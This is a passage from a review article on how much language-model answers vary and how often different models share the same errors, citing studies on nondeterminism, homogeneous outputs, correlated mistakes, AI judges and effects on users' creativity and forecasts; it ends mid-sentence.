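Users rarely type identical words, and differences in wording can change the answer more than rounding does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero on two small, older models. The number of distinct texts was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Rewording the prompts raised those shares to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new text.

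A difference due to wording has a cause in the question, so it isn't noise, but it can look like noise to the people who ask. Suppose half of the million people word the rice question in a way that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, and the other half in a way that gives it 0.45. Sampling misleads 700,000 of them, as before. Greedy decoding misleads the 500,000 who used the first wording and nobody who used the second. Asking again in the same words wouldn't help the first group, but rephrasing might.

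Memory makes answers differ more from user to user. Many assistants store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts, so the same question reaches the model with different text around it. This can improve the advice, for instance when the assistant knows that someone has a weak immune system, but it can also create mistakes that only one user gets. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The best system tested handled 55.2% of the questions correctly. A user might get the same mistake every time, because the outdated memory stays in place.

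Differences in web search explain only part of the variation. When two ChatGPT answers in the *Ask Again* data used the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists still averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical order.

### Versions and routes

A model sold under one name can behave differently depending on which service runs it. Suzuki asked each of the 14 deployments to judge whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a given requirement, using the labels "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". Each deployment received 70 prompts, five times on each of two days. At temperature zero, the text of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on 2 through Amazon's. Its label changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's, a difference small enough to be chance.

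Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave a prompt the same label within a single day, but for one or two prompts, depending on the route, the label changed from the first day to the second. The model's name stayed the same. Everyone who asks on Monday may therefore get one answer and everyone who asks on Tuesday another, and users who compare answers from the same day would not see the difference.

### How alike are the answers?

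These sources of variation could produce very different answers. Two research groups disagree about how much one model's answers to open-ended requests actually vary.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 such requests from each of 25 models. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how closely the embeddings pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. At temperature 1, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. At temperature 2, with a sampling method that drops very unlikely tokens, the average still exceeded 0.8 in 61.2% of cases. Pairs of answers picked at random from the whole collection typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

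Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, since answers to different requests share neither topic nor format. As a stricter baseline, they used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, so two answers can look nearly identical by this measure and still differ in substance. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

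Some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But neither group collected answers from people, so we can't tell from these data whether 50 answers from a model are more alike than answers from 50 people would be.

To examine the ideas directly, Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers to a similar request, one about rivers and one about weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1%. In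 the data that Jiang and colleagues had shared, it was 90.2%.

So the criticism weakens the similarity scores but leaves strong evidence of repetition on this topic. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and they found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The rare metaphors also show that the models can produce alternatives, even if most users who ask for a metaphor for time will get a river.

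Comparing one-word answers avoids the problem with embeddings, because two words either match or don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each.

In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of the answers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80%, including "oak" for trees and "hammer" for tools, both at 95%. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" in 46% of cases.

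These shares pool all the models, so they don't measure how often one model repeats itself. The census measures that by counting each model's distinct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave about 1.6 distinct answers per eight tries. It always named gouda when asked for a cheese and mango when asked for a fruit. A model can differ from most others and still give all its users the same answer.

The census also includes a comparison with people, which the embedding studies lack. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had data on people's answers, the models' pooled answers were more concentrated than people's. Word frequency explains little of this concentration. If words were drawn from the models' own answers in proportion to how common they are in ordinary text, the leading answer would have an average share of 12%, compared with 63% in the census.

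### Why training narrows the range

Developers first pretrain a model on a large collection of text, then usually train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, in preference training, people or other models rate answers, and the model learns to produce the kind that gets high ratings. Researchers have suspected for years that these later stages make a model's answers less varied.

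In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) coined the title term for cases where a model's answers vary less than the human-written text it learned from. Unlike algorithmic monoculture, it concerns the output of a single model. They compared reviews of 742 books by readers and by models. The average tone of readers' reviews ranged from very negative to very positive across books, while the averages for an early Llama chat model were mostly above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures and role-play prompts did not solve the problem. For programming tasks, the models used fewer kinds of algorithm than people did, but more of their solutions were correct and efficient. Narrowing can therefore reduce errors when some answers are better than others, but it can also hide information when readers need to know the spread of opinion.

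A short calculation shows how preference training can do this. A common version rewards answers that raters like and penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the earlier probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities are

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that raters have a mild taste for the familiar, so that among equally good answers the reward rises with how likely the answer already was: $r(y) = \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$. Then

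$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

This has the same form as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the model. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$ (invented values), the exponent is 3. A model that compared time to a river in 50% of its answers, to a weaver in 30% and to a thief in 20% would then choose the river 78% of the time and the thief 5%.

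The same exponent would raise the probability of the wrong "yes" about the rice from 0.70 to 0.93. Raters who know the right answer can prevent that. Here, an extra reward of 0.13 for "no" would be enough to make it the more likely answer. Preference training therefore corrects mistakes that raters recognize, but it can reinforce the ones they miss. The overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured in assistants is consistent with this, though other steps in training could also cause it.

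Recent evidence suggests that much of the narrowing happens before preference training. Parikh tested three openly published training sequences at intermediate stages. Supervised fine-tuning moved the models furthest towards the common one-word answers, and later stages changed little. This is possibly because fine-tuning often shows the model a single good answer to each request, although many would be acceptable. Other studies cited in the census differ on the timing. Fortier and colleagues found convergence already present after supervised fine-tuning, while Liu traced the narrowing within a single model mainly to preference training. The studies use different measures, so both stages may contribute. Raters' preference for familiar answers can't fully explain the one-word results, because most of the change came before anyone's ratings were used.

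### Different words and different answers

The measurements so far mix two quantities: how much the wording varies at random, and how much the substance varies. They can be separated exactly. Let $Y$ be the full text of an answer and $C$ its content, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Entropy, written $H$, measures in bits how unpredictable something is, and because the text determines the content,

$$H(Y) = H(C) + H(Y \mid C)$$

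The first term on the right is variation in substance, and the second is variation in wording once the substance is fixed. Suppose the model can phrase each answer about the rice in 1,000 equally likely ways. At a 0.70/0.30 split, the substance contributes 0.88 bits and the wording 9.97. If the model instead always said "yes", in 1,000 different ways, the total would fall only from 10.85 bits to 9.97. Two users would almost never see the same text in either case, even though all million users would get the wrong answer in the second.

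Variation in substance is what matters for error. The medical-device test recorded both the label and the full text of each answer, so it shows how much variation in substance can differ from variation in wording. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts had results that did not all match across five runs on the same day.

| Model and route | Label differed | Cited passages differed | Full text differed |
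|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |

The full text of the last three varied on every prompt, yet on most prompts the label stayed the same. Longer reasoning adds more randomly chosen tokens, but here it made the labels more consistent. When Suzuki reduced reasoning in the eight deployments that allowed it, the number of prompts with a changing label rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service, it rose from 14 to 42.

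Models can also be consistent on questions without an agreed answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models which of two patients should get a scarce treatment when one had harmed their own health. Individual models often gave the same answer in most trials. The models usually chose to let chance decide, whereas most human participants favoured the patient who was less to blame. Users who asked these models would mostly get the same moral position, even if the explanations varied.

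When a question has one right answer, disagreement between users sets a minimum error rate, because whenever two people get different answers, at least one of them is wrong. If a fraction $D$ of pairs disagree, the average error rate must be at least $D/2$. Two runs of GPT-6 Luna through Azure gave different labels 13.7% of the time, so if each prompt has one correct label, at least 6.9% of the model's labels were wrong. Agreement doesn't set a maximum error rate, so although Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each of the 70 prompts that day, it could still have been wrong on all of them.

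## Do different models make different mistakes?

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer can ask a rival assistant. How much this helps depends on how often the second model is also wrong when the first is. If two models each got 20% of questions wrong and their errors were independent, the second would be right on 80% of the questions the first got wrong.

But some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models are wrong 5% of the time on half the questions and 35% of the time on the other half, and that on any one question their errors are independent. Each model's average error rate is still 20%, but both are wrong on $(0.05^2 + 0.35^2)/2$, or 6.25%, of the questions, instead of the 4% expected if all questions were equally hard. The second model is therefore wrong 31% of the time when the first one is. This overlap would occur even if the two companies shared no data, methods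 or staff. The formula for two users of one sampled model also applies here and gives an error correlation of 0.14.

When a question has several possible wrong answers, it also matters whether the two models give the same one. A user who sees two different answers can tell that something is wrong, but matching wrong answers seem to confirm each other.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem in ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. The Airbus A310 had two such programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

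Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

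About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students had named similar parts as the most difficult. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply calling some of the criticism inaccurate.

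In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write whole programs. They combined five such systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the original entry test. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. They traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

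Combining programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input on average.

### The same wrong answer from rival models

Language models' errors overlap too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

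| Leaderboard | Models | Matches expected if wrong answers were random | Matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM matched more often than chance would predict. In the most surprising case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

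Suppose someone seeks a second opinion by asking both of the invented models with a 20% error rate. When the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 31% of the time. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as on HELM, the second repeats the first's mistake $0.31 \times 0.60$, or 19%, of the time. If the errors were independent and the wrong answers random, it would do so 7% of the time.

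Models from different companies agree nearly as often as models from the same company. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how agreement depends on the two models' features. On HELM, it predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and only 2 points more if they come from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company adds about 7 points and sharing a base architecture adds about 8.

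Accuracy has a larger effect on HELM. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted agreement rises by 13.5 points. This may partly reflect the questions that accurate models still get wrong. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose them more often. If the official answer is wrong, two good models that both give the correct answer would also be counted as making the same mistake.

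Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that uses the models' probabilities as well as their top answers. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, a comparison of top answers would count a complete disagreement, although the models are nearly identical. The observed agreement is instead

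$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. This is the chance that two people get the same answer if each asks a different model and both models sample at temperature 1.

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Even if their errors were independent, two models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of the questions. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ that independent models would reach if they gave the right answer the same average probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. Their measure is

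$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both sets of questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

### Asking a second model to check

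A user can show one model's answer to a second model and ask whether it is right, but the second model can approve a mistake that it would have made itself. In the HELM data, Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason.

Goel and colleagues give an example in which this changed a ranking. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

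A checker of a very different design may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. All four graded the same material, including essays and chatbot replies. When Jev was confident but disagreed with the human graders, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the best possible cutoff for uncertainty.

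Some of these shared errors may be differences in grading standards. On six of the seven sets graded on a scale, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than people did. If the human graders followed conventions that weren't in the instructions, the AI systems' marks would all differ from theirs in the same direction.

### Similar models or hard questions?

The agreement in these studies could arise because the models are alike or because some questions are hard for any model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that how much similarity an analyst finds depends heavily on the null model, the assumption about how much independent models would agree. In the simplest null model, two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both right or both wrong with probability

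$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The simple formula gives an expected agreement of 68% for the two invented models, which are each right 80% of the time. But they actually match on 72.5% of the questions, because both do better on the easy half than on the hard half. An analyst using the formula would report excess agreement, even though the models err independently on every question.

Jo and colleagues therefore added difficulty, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that model $j$ is right on item $i$ is

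$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the ability of model $j$, $d_i$ is higher for easier items, and $a_i$ is how much ability helps on item $i$. The function $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimated these values from the answers, subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result, and measured how strongly the differences were correlated between models.

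They did this for HELM and the Hugging Face leaderboard. On both, most of the excess agreement disappeared once the null model included difficulty. For some pairs, a strongly positive correlation became slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues had concluded that question difficulty was not a significant confounder, because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. They were trying to explain why better models are more alike, whereas Jo and colleagues examined how much models agree overall. Difficulty could account for much of the overall agreement without explaining why better models agree more.

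The new null model also discounts some shared mistakes that matter to users. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the fit could account for models' tendency to choose a particular wrong option. Models that all choose that option then no longer count as unusually similar. If every model had learned the same myth about overnight rice from the web, the analysis could attribute their shared error to the question, although every user would still get bad advice.

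### How similar models hide their similarity

The analysis estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so it can miss a monoculture when the models are alike. If ten identical copies of one model all use greedy decoding, they all get each question right or all get it wrong, and every question looks either trivial or impossible. The predictions then match the results almost perfectly, leaving no correlation for the test to detect.

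Jo and colleagues observed this with real systems. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the correlations between those models became indistinguishable from noise. The correlations reappeared as they added models from other companies, because questions that OpenAI's models missed and others got right no longer looked hard for every model.

The researchers repeated the test with 57 simple models trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these used the same method, random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated when analysed alone, but their similarity showed after the researchers added other kinds of model, including 25 artificial ones that made errors at random.

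Adding more hidden variables to a null model can account for still more agreement. Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough null model can reproduce any pattern of joint errors. They did this by giving each combination of right and wrong results its own type of question, on which the models are certain to produce that combination. Analysts therefore can't tell from the data alone how much agreement is excessive. They have to decide which causes of agreement to treat as expected, and Jo and colleagues recommend justifying that choice by theory and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable null models.

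Jo and colleagues' own check gave different results for the two leaderboards. When they allowed each model two kinds of ability, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters. The clusters corresponded to the models' developers and families, not to strengths in different subjects, and the researchers took this as evidence of some monoculture. On HELM, a single ability that closely tracked accuracy was enough to describe the models. The researchers could not tell whether those models were independent or so alike that the data could not show it.

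Researchers who compare models with people, as Parikh did for one-word answers, don't have to estimate difficulty from the models, but their result then depends on which people they choose.

### How often does every model fail?

A person looking for one right answer cares about how often all the available models are wrong, and that rate doesn't depend on the null model. If every assistant gives bad advice about the rice, the person is misled whether the models share a flaw or the question is hard. The cause does affect the remedy, because models trained on different data could correct a shared myth but might do no better on a question that is hard for any model.

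On tests with many models, it is rare for all of them to get the same question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its sample missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%. Each of these 160 questions had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer.

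Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. They were interested in people who receive decisions from many institutions, such as job applicants whom every employer's model might reject. They found that the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt produced some variety even with a single model.

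These two findings are compatible because adding models to a comparison can only reduce the number of cases on which all of them fail. A sample of 50 will usually include at least one model that answers differently from the rest, perhaps only because it is weak and makes scattered errors. Most people consult far fewer models. The two invented models with 20% error rates are both wrong on 6.25% of questions, several times the share that all 37 models got wrong.

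As with asking one model repeatedly, getting a right answer from one of several models helps only someone who can recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. But of the models that got a question wrong, on average 87% chose the same wrong option. Following the majority gave an accuracy of 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

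### Which models fail together less often?

Some pairs of models share fewer mistakes than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to identify them from answers to unrelated questions. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how different the texts were with a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If the two texts have lengths $a$ and $b$ after compression, with $a$ the shorter, and the two joined together compress to length $c$, the distance is

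$$\frac{c-a}{b}$$

When two texts share many patterns, they take up little more space compressed together than one of them does alone, so the distance between them is small. Two texts can seem close just because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in each text, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the scrambled distances.

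They call what remains "inferred generative-process diversity", meaning differences between the processes that could have produced the texts. These differences are inferred from the models' output, which doesn't reveal how a company built its model. They could come from a model's instructions or sampling settings as well as its training.

Tieman and Markou then checked how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests, after correcting for chance. Pairs whose texts differed more gave the same wrong answer less often. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122) after accounting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten tests, but the interval for the individual test excluded zero on only four of them.

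The corrected rate of joint failure fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar texts to 0.086 among the fifth of pairs with the most different texts. Distance in meaning, which researchers usually measure with embeddings, made almost no difference on its own, with rates of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends. Two assistants whose answers to open-ended questions differ in meaning can therefore still make the same mistakes on factual questions.

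The remaining 0.086 may partly reflect hard questions. The correction for chance allows for how tempting each question's wrong answers are, but assumes that a model is equally likely to be wrong on every question. Hard questions would therefore raise the rate for all pairs, including models that have nothing in common. They are less likely to explain the gap between similar and different pairs, since all of them answered the same questions.

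## Does a shared model make its users think and write alike?

The error counts so far measured how many wrong answers people received. A person who reads that overnight rice is safe may know better, check elsewhere or ignore the advice, so the number of people who end up wrong depends on how often they accept what they read.

*Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved about 46% of the problems. People who had it solved 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.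 They opened the chat on more than half of the trials, and when they did, they followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time.

These figures give a rough idea of how much of a model's sameness reaches its users. Suppose everyone gets the same answer to each problem, half of those answers are wrong, and the problems are otherwise equally hard. The users' error rate is 0.29 when the answer is right and 0.69 when it is wrong. The variance of that rate across problems is 0.04, and dividing it by $p(1-p)$, about 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.16 between users' errors. The model's answers have a correlation of 1, so people's own judgement removes most of it. But 0.16 is still a lot, since it gives the number of wrong users in a million a standard deviation of about 200,000.

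Participants were far more likely to override a chatbot's wrong advice when they earned money for right answers and got immediate feedback, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). A faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. People followed the AI more if they trusted AI more, and less if they enjoyed thinking problems through.

### Do the models' errors reach forecasters?

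The experiments used a chatbot rigged to be wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked at whether real models' errors spread to real forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast.

Spiro put 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the average over the three pairs was 0.77. The average was 0.78 without the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

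The 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared beliefs than it looks, because the same outcome enters both errors. Take two forecasters who pick probabilities at random between 40% and 60%, each without regard to the other or to the question. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of about 0.99. The figure does show that asking all three models gains little. The average of $k$ equally good forecasts whose errors have correlation $r$ is worth

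$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones, which comes to 1.2 for the three models (Spiro gives 1.3).

To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each one, he compared the last community forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models could both have been moving towards the truth, so he fitted

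$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1(o-p) + \beta_2(m-p)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the community forecast, $p$ its earlier value, $o$ the outcome and $m$ the models' forecast. The estimate of $\beta_2$, the models' separate pull, was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the models were 40 percentage points above the community, it would have moved about one point towards them, and the data fit anything from one point away to three points towards.

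The test found no sign of a large transfer, but it was weak, with a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covers only the first months after ChatGPT's launch, before any of the three models existed, so it could detect ChatGPT's influence only if the early version leaned the same way as those models. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, since their average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best of the three, though that reason weakens as models improve.

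Spiro also compared average errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, the community's pattern of errors across five subjects closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87), which suggests that the models had learned people's biases from their writing. Afterwards the resemblance disappeared (−0.28). On technology questions, people had overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points, as the models did, but later underestimated it by 8. Forecasters may have been correcting for AI overconfidence. But the later technology figure comes from only eight questions, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

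### Stories and ideas

A shared source of ideas can make people's creative work more alike, even though there is no right answer to copy. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 293 people were asked to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Most people who could request ideas did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

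Compared with stories written alone, stories were rated 5.4% higher for novelty when writers were offered one idea and 8.1% higher when they were offered five. Ratings for usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story was, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story's embedding was to the average of the others in its group. On a 100-point scale, this similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. Stories written alone covered a range of 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, since each writer gained from the help while the collection became less varied.

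*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working without it. The peer-reviewed version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that work made with AI was more alike by 0.334 standard deviations overall. This effect is small but statistically significant, and publication bias did not explain it. If the scores are normally distributed, a random piece made with AI is closer to its group than a random piece made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

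According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the effect was strongest for defined problems, such as improving public transport, and weaker for very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan also describes a small effect outside the laboratory, in essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Other things also changed over those years, so these comparisons are less conclusive than the experiments.

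### Who supplies the idea

Whether a shared model makes its users think and write alike depends largely on what they use it for. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people complete the sentence "It feels like ___. This is because ___" about experiences such as a boring class. Some worked alone, some first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, and some invented their own metaphor and then saw suggested explanations for it. The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the others in its group, so higher numbers mean less variety.

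| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests only the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI-suggested metaphors clearly reduced variety, while help with the explanation had no detectable effect on the metaphors. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, the texts of people who got that help had also become more alike, so the help standardized how people expressed their ideas but not the ideas themselves. Non-native speakers contributed more variety than native speakers, except when the AI supplied the metaphors. The experiment was too small to show that the AI had narrowed this difference.

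Answers from every human group, even those given metaphors, varied more than groups of answers from models run at default settings and told to play the same writers.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested the same question by adding one person to a chain of AI writers. Each story passed through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. Raters found the stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains, but the all-AI stories were less varied. Having a person do the planning made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and the added variety lasted through all the later AI stages. Having a person do the revising also added variety but lowered the creativity ratings, while having a person write or review added much less variety. One likely reason is that the AI tended to keep and elaborate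 what was already in a draft, whereas people more often cut or transformed it.

Style converges more readily than content. When three older models rewrote thousands of human texts, variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21–50%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, with similarity scores above 0.95 for 87% of the texts. People who use AI to edit may therefore sound alike and still disagree, although in this study the models did all the rewriting and nobody could reject a change.

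### A narrower range of facts

For people who use assistants to learn about a subject, the range of facts they get matters more than style. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured that range for 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025. They asked the systems about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and K-pop, phrasing the request 200 ways for each topic. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

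Their measure comes from ecology, where researchers use it to compare the variety of species. If $p_i$ is the share of all claims that belong to group $i$, the diversity is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

This can be read as an effective number of different claims. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the diversity is about 2.6.

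GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 Google results per topic, so search was at least 18.7% more varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers' sample of search results was less complete. Letting a model consult web pages made its claims more varied, but larger models were less varied than smaller ones. On topics tied to a particular country, the claims matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one in five of the eight countries tested.

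The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) presented these results as a warning of "knowledge collapse". Wright and colleagues take the term from the researcher Andrew Peterson, who uses it to describe people getting human knowledge through AI systems that pass on an ever narrower part of it. But in Wright and colleagues' data, newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest increases in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3.

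The comparison with search also concerns what is available, not what people read. Few people open 40 results, and if most read only the top one, search users could end up with a narrower range of facts than chatbot users. The measure also includes claims whether or not they are true, so a system could raise its score by making more varied mistakes.

### Shared and personal assistants

Some assistants adapt to the person who uses them, which might keep people's writing different. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of when this works. It describes a writer's style by how often they choose each of several forms, such as "don't" or "do not". Writer $i$ gradually moves towards

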